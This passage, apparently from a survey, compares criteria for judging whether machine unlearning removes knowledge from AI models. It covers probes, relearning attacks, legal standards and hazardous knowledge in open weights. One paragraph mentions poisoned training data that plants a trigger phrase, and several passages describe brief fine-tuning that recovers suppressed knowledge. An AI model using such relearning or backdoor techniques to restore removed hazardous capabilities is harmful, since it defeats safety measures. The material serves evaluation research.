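Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, show why such differences matter once someone trains the model further. Suppose a model scores how likely a statement is to be true by multiplying each feature of its representation by a weight and adding up the results. These final weights are the *head*. Two true statements about viruses have these representations:

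| Statement | Retrained model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Used for relearning | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Held out | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Both heads start at (0, 0), so both models score both statements 0. The attacker takes one training step on the first statement, which changes each head to (1, 0). The retrained model then scores the held-out statement 0 and the altered model scores it 1, although the two models agreed on every output before that step.

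In general, a step on one example changes the score of another in proportion to the dot product of their representations. Let K be the table of these dot products for every pair of examples. Dolgova and colleagues take one step on each example in turn, always starting from the same two models, and prove that

Σᵢ ‖difference in predictions after a step on example i‖² / (η²‖gᵢ‖²) = ‖K_retrained − K_altered‖²

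η is the step size and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output on example i. In the virus example, both sides equal 2. If the two tables differ, at least one step breaks the agreement. The result covers a single step that changes only the head, so it does not predict what happens when an attacker trains the whole network for more steps.

Their experiments suggest that the differences matter in practice. They used each of eight unlearning methods to remove 20 percent of an image model's training data, then froze each model's representations and trained a new head to recognize 102 kinds of flower. The model retrained without that data reached 90.3 percent accuracy, and the unlearned models ranged from 75.5 to 89.7 percent. The method that came closest to the retrained model on the usual accuracy measures had the largest mismatch in features on the forget set and one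 of the largest gaps after partial relearning.

Training a model to imitate a reference can also leave a signal that a linear probe can read. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a linear classifier to recognize a language model's hidden states on several sequences it had memorized, then tested the classifier on another memorized sequence. It worked on every model they tested, and it still worked after unlearning with five published objectives, after weight editing, and after training the model to imitate one that had never memorized the text.

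The entity router in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* is an extreme case of matching outputs without removing information. It sends any question that names a forgotten subject to the version of the model from before it learned the facts, and everything else to the version that knows them. Its answers about the forgotten subjects are right for a model that never learned the facts, but the system still contains all of them. The router failed the paper's test for remaining knowledge in 35 of 45 cases and passed in the other 10. Anyone who could read the weights would find the version that knows the facts.

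### What independence guarantees

Statistical independence implies linear guardedness, because classes with the same distribution have the same mean. The converse is false, as the four-corners example showed.

If a layer's activations are independent of a concept, later layers also cannot recover information about it. This follows from the data processing inequality, which *LEACE* cites. If all the activations at layer 20 were jointly independent of the right option, the model's choice would be too, and its accuracy would be exactly 25 percent if each of the four options were right equally often.

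This conclusion doesn't apply to the bypassed model for one of two reasons. The eraser may only equalize class means, so later layers can use information that remains in nonlinear form. Or it may act on the vector of a single word, while later layers get the answer from the vectors of other words. Something similar probably happened in BERT, where *LEACE* found that removing part-of-speech information from any single layer before layer 8 did little harm to the model's predictions.

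Even complete erasure at every layer would not imply retrain equivalence, because erasure only removes features, while retraining can create ones that the original model never had. Dolgova and colleagues construct a dataset in which a simple shortcut predicts the label everywhere. A more complicated pattern also predicts the label in the retained data, but in a small forget set it is stronger and predicts the wrong label. These opposite correlations cancel in the full dataset, so the original model learns only the shortcut. A model retrained without the forget set, however small that set is, learns the complicated pattern and comes to rely on it.

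Deeb and Roger define removal as zero mutual information between the altered weights and the answers, and this definition implies the most about the other criteria. Anything a tester computes from such weights is independent of the answers, provided that whatever else the tester uses is unrelated to them. Probes therefore find no trace of the answers at any layer, the model answers ordinary questions with chance accuracy, and training it on unrelated facts recovers none of the answers. As Deeb and Roger note, the definition makes sense only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. It does not imply retrain equivalence, because a model with all its weights set to zero satisfies it.

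The definition is also stricter than requiring that no practical tester can extract the information. *LEACE* raises the possibility that a representation holds a concept in encrypted form, in which case the information would still be there but nobody without the key could feasibly read it.

### What low accuracy and resistance guarantee

Near-random accuracy alone guarantees very little, because a model can score 25 percent on four-choice questions with its knowledge intact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder on each layer of models that had undergone unlearning on *TOFU*, *MUSE* and WMDP, and concluded that most unlearning methods make the model's output step insensitive to information that the layers still contain.

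Information can also remain in a model when a probe scores low. When Rupa and Andy suppressed the signal of memorization, the probe's accuracy fell below chance, but the memorized and ordinary sequences were still separable. Reversing the probe's answers would recover part of the signal.

Models with nearly equal forget-set accuracy can differ in how well they resist relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* compared an unlearning method with and without an added component at checkpoints where both versions had almost the same accuracy on forgotten questions. After relearning on other facts, the version with the component consistently answered fewer held-out questions correctly on both datasets.

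Lower forget-set accuracy may go with a worse match to the retrained model. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested this on models that handle images and text. In four of five settings, models with lower forget-set accuracy were further from the retrained model, and the pooled rank correlation between accuracy and distance was −0.51. Part of this association may come from the distance measure, which includes forget-set accuracy.

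The same problem affects tests that look only for signs of remaining knowledge. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, 322 altered models passed such a test, but only 28 percent of them were equivalent to models that had never learned the information, within the variation between retrainings.

Accuracy on forgotten questions also doesn't measure abilities that the model learned from the forget set and can apply to new questions. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model, without permission, on mathematics solutions written by another company's model. The developer could make the model fail on those problems while keeping its improved reasoning on new ones. A model retrained without the solutions would not have that improvement.

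If a model passes a test of resistance to recovery, its accuracy on ordinary questions is limited to the highest score the tester accepts, and only if the test includes those questions. If the tester accepts anything up to the retrained model's 41 percent, the retrained model passes with 40 percent on ordinary questions. Resistance implies linear guardedness at a layer only if the test includes the best linear probe there and requires that the probe's loss be no lower than that of a constant prediction.

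### The twelve pairs

The table lists each ordered pair. "Guesser", "bypassed", "retrained" and "damaged" refer to the invented models.

| If a model passes | does it also pass | Answer, and the condition that would make it true | Cases against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear guardedness | Retrain equivalence | No. The model would also have to match the reference in every other respect. | Bypassed, damaged; retrained classifiers are themselves unguarded (Yong and colleagues) |
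| Linear guardedness | Near-random accuracy | No, unless the whole layer is fully independent of the answer. | Bypassed; BERT without parts of speech at one layer (*LEACE*) |
| Linear guardedness | Elicitation resistance | No, unless the tester can only fit linear probes at that layer. | Bypassed; RMU on Zephyr-7B, where probes failed and brief training succeeded |
| Retrain equivalence | Linear guardedness | Only if the reference is guarded. | Retrained; the classifier whose probe found 45% of airplanes (Yong and colleagues) |
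| Retrain equivalence | Near-random accuracy | Only if the reference scores near chance. | Retrained; the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, at about 34% on the harder questions |
| Retrain equivalence | Elicitation resistance | Yes, to the reference's level, if the distributions of weights match. Matching outputs is not enough. | For outputs only: the Korean and arithmetic models of Lee and colleagues |
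| Near-random accuracy | Linear guardedness | No. | Guesser; POUR-P, at 0% on its own answers and 83% by probe (Yong and colleagues) |
| Near-random accuracy | Retrain equivalence | No, even if the reference also scores near chance. | Guesser, damaged; UNSIR (Yong and colleagues) |
| Near-random accuracy | Elicitation resistance | No, unless the tester can only ask the same questions. | Guesser; RMU on Zephyr-7B |
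| Elicitation resistance | Linear guardedness | Only if the tests include the best linear probe and the standard is a constant prediction. | Retrained |
| Elicitation resistance | Retrain equivalence | No. | Damaged; TAR, which lost about 11 points of general knowledge |
| Elicitation resistance | Near-random accuracy | Only if the tests include ordinary questions and the passing score is near chance. | Retrained; the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues |

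## Which criterion should a claim of removal be held to?

A model can pass one of the four criteria and fail the others, so researchers disagree about which one a developer must meet before saying that a model has unlearned something. They disagree partly about what "unlearned" means and partly about what removal is for.

### What "unlearning" should mean

Yoon and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for retrain equivalence with a precisely specified forget set, and they suggest other names for methods with other aims. Gradient ascent and NPO, which lower the probability of chosen answers, would count as suppression. RMU, which scrambles activations, would be obfuscation. Replacing one fact with another would be editing, and training a model to say "I don't know" would be refusal.

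One argument is that a forget set is a definite list of data, while forgetting a topic depends on what someone counts as part of the topic. A developer asked to make a model forget Stephen King might remove facts about his life, quotations from his novels, or discussion of the film adaptations, so two developers could both report success after removing different things.

Yoon and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the benchmarks. The table includes RWKU, which uses fill-in-the-blank questions, membership inference and adversarial prompts to test whether real-world knowledge has been removed.

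| Benchmark | Comparison with a retrained model | What it measures, according to Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Yes, though some later users drop it | Unlearning, when researchers keep the comparison |
| MUSE | For privacy leakage, but not for recitation or knowledge of the text | Closeness to retraining on privacy, and control of outputs on the other two |
| RWKU | No | How robustly a method suppresses knowledge |
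| WMDP | No | How far a method suppresses a capability |

Their definition is most useful when the harm is something other than the model repeating the data. An attacker might plant training examples that make a model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Testing the model on those examples would not show whether the phrase still triggers the misbehavior, but a model that matched one retrained without them would no longer respond to the phrase. Yoon and colleagues cite a study in which existing methods often failed to remove such effects.

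Many researchers use "unlearning" more broadly. For example, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) defines it as selectively removing information while keeping a model's general usefulness, with no mention of retraining. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes another pair of terms in its title. Yoon and colleagues would accept compromise terms such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" if writers tied each one to a guarantee and a baseline.

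A reader could not tell from the new names how well a method works. The labels "suppression" and "obfuscation", for example, would not show that NPO resisted brief further training better than RMU did on Zephyr-7B, so a developer would still have to report the test.

### Sorting methods by intention

Ren and colleagues use "unlearning" for both removing and suppressing knowledge, and sort methods by what their designers intended. Gradient ascent and NPO are meant to remove knowledge from the weights, while refusal training and RMU are meant only to keep it out of the outputs.

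Their own survey shows that what a method is intended to do is a poor guide to what it does. In one experiment, researchers compared a model's representations of questions about three groups of *TOFU*'s invented authors: those to be forgotten, those to be kept, and those the model had never seen. Before unlearning, the three groups looked similar. Afterward, the kept and never-seen groups were still close together, but the forgotten group had moved far away. If the model had lost the forgotten authors, it should have represented them like the authors it had never seen. In another experiment, a model could no longer answer a question about retained material when a forgotten question appeared beside it in the prompt. Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent turns the forgotten material into a signal that triggers wrong answers.

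They then argue that many products do not need true removal, and that it is enough for the model not to reproduce the material under expected conditions of use. They suggest that data-protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* ranks these purposes in the opposite order. It holds that suppression is enough for copyrighted text, that personal data requires weakening the model's internal representations, and that hazardous knowledge requires "true forgetting", meaning equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. It finds that none of the methods it reviews reliably achieves this.

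The two surveys assume different testers. Suppression may be adequate for a company that keeps its weights private and can watch for misuse, but it offers little protection against someone who can train the model further. The right criterion therefore depends on the purpose of the removal and the access people will have to the model.

### A deletion request

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data and suppressing outputs serve different legal purposes. If a person objects that a company trained on their records without consent, blocking certain answers does not address the complaint. In other cases, the law requires suppression. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google had to keep certain links out of search results in member states, but it did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying information. Lawyers still dispute how the right to erasure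 applies to trained models.

Retrain equivalence fits a complaint about the use of records, as long as the developer can find them all. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed to what the model learned. Suppose a hospital deletes a patient's file but misses a discharge letter in another folder. A model could match the retrained reference perfectly and still reflect the letter, because the reference was trained on it too. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, nevertheless consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning, since the data are specific and identifiable. They add that the law treats deletion as a yes-or-no matter, while existing checks can give only probabilities.

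A developer might instead claim that the whole model is anonymous, so that data-protection law does not apply to it. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the law across Europe, when such a claim is justified. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets two conditions for a model trained on personal data:

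- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident, must also be insignificant.

Regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. They look at factors including the cost and time involved, the technology available, and any additional information a person might have. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the developer tried.

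This standard most resembles elicitation resistance. It accounts for the tester's access and budget and sets the tolerance at "insignificant", although the EDPB gives no number. It also applies to each person separately. Suppose attackers can extract full records for 100 of 100,000 people and nothing about the rest. Their average success rate is 0.1 percent, but the model fails the standard for those 100 people. Attacks such as U-LiRA, which make a separate decision for each example, suit this requirement better than attacks that report an average.

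A model can be anonymous without being retrain-equivalent, and the reverse. According to the EDPB, if a developer trains a model unlawfully on personal data but then anonymizes it, the earlier violation should not affect the lawfulness of operating the model, even though the data shaped its weights. Conversely, retraining without one patient's records may satisfy that patient's request while leaving other patients' data extractable. A developer who claims to have deleted someone's data should therefore compare its model with a retrained one, and a developer who claims anonymity should report attempts to extract personal data.

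### A copyright claim

Copyright covers the expression in a work but not its facts or ideas. It may therefore be lawful for a model to state a fact from a newspaper article, even if reproducing the article would infringe. Near-random accuracy is a poor criterion here, because a model could fail it by correctly answering questions about facts that anyone may use. Testing whether users can elicit the protected text comes closer to the legal question.

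Such a test works best for verbatim copying. US courts also ask whether an output is "substantially similar" to the original, and Bogen and colleagues note that no formula determines this. A filter that blocks pictures resembling Spiderman might also block lawful parodies. The filter probably has to learn what Spiderman looks like, so the developer may have removed the character from the image generator but not from the whole system.

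Retraining could also come up as evidence. A company accused of copying might train a second model without the plaintiff's work and show that this model produces similar pictures, suggesting that the work was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues reject this reasoning because copies or adaptations of the work may remain in the training data. They also doubt the opposite argument, that the work was the cause if the second model produces different pictures, because two models trained on the same data can also differ.

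### A fairness requirement

Linear guardedness is not enough for an employer who must ensure that a classifier that screens job applicants does not favour men over women. It guarantees that any linear score computed from the representation has the same average for both groups, but the employer invites people whose scores exceed a cutoff. If half of the men score 0.2, the other half score 0.8 and every woman scores 0.5, both groups average 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.6, the employer invites half of the men and none of the women.

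The requirement may instead be that equally qualified men and women have the same chance of being invited. Guardedness across all applicants does not ensure this either. In the *LEACE* experiment with biographies, refitting the profession classifier after erasing gender brought back most of its bias.

Linear guardedness can therefore support a claim about the representation, but a claim about fairness also needs measurements of the classifier's decisions, including among equally qualified people. Fairness also depends on how people use those decisions. Bogen and colleagues mention risk scores for reoffending, where a model's scores are distinct from how a magistrate uses them to decide on bail. Retrain equivalence doesn't address the employer's requirement, because the employer needs to stop using an attribute and has no particular records to delete.

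### Hazardous knowledge in published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't force users to run the model behind its filters, and anyone can train the model further. Resistance to ordinary prompts is therefore too weak a criterion. Barez and colleagues regard the usual benchmark scores as useful for tracking progress but unsuitable for safety decisions. They call for adversarial tests that include manipulating a model's internals and training it further, and they want removal to hold when prompts are reworded, without harming the model's other abilities.

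Retrain equivalence is not enough either, because a model trained only on the remaining data may still give dangerous answers. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless knowledge, and Bogen and colleagues observe that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules.

A claim of removal is best held to resistance to elicitation, where the tester's budget includes further training of the model. The tester should compare the altered model with one trained on filtered data, and set an absolute limit on what either may reveal. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues come closest to resisting elicitation in this way, since they withstood long training on specialist papers.

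Passing this test would still not show that the model is harmless, because harm also depends on what its users know. Someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule might ask the model to explain a difficult step. Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning can limit what a model contains or produces but cannot control what people do with its outputs.

### What a claim should state

Readers can judge a claim of removal if it states five things:

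- **Target:** the records, concept or facts that the developer tried to remove, and how it identified them.
- **Tester:** what the tester could see and change, such as answers, activations or weights.
- **Budget:** the number of prompts, labelled examples or training tokens, and the range of settings tried.
- **Reference:** the score or model that counts as success. Yoon and colleagues also want developers to explain how they made any reference model.
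- **Tolerance:** how far the result may be from the reference, and whether the limit applies on average or to every case.

The EDPB asks for similar details when a developer claims that a model is anonymous. Ideally, the developer's documents should include the test results and state who tested the model, when, how and to what extent.

For example, these details matter when judging the claim by Jang, Hossain and colleagues that RMU removes knowledge robustly. The table applies the list to their tests of Zephyr-7B.

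| Item | What the tests covered | What "robust" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Knowledge that the WMDP biology questions test | Hazardous biology outside the quiz |
| Tester | Someone who writes prompts, sees answer probabilities and reads activations | Someone who changes activations or weights |
| Budget | About ten variations of the questions, and linear probes at every layer | Automated prompt searches and further training |
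| Reference | The 25 percent expected from guessing | The score of a model that never saw the hazardous papers, which could be higher |
| Tolerance | Accuracy rose little from about 30 percent | How large a rise would count as failure |

The evidence supports the narrower claim that RMU withstood these prompts and linear probes. That claim holds even though Łucki and colleagues reversed most of RMU's effect with brief further training, which readers would not expect if RMU were described as "robust".
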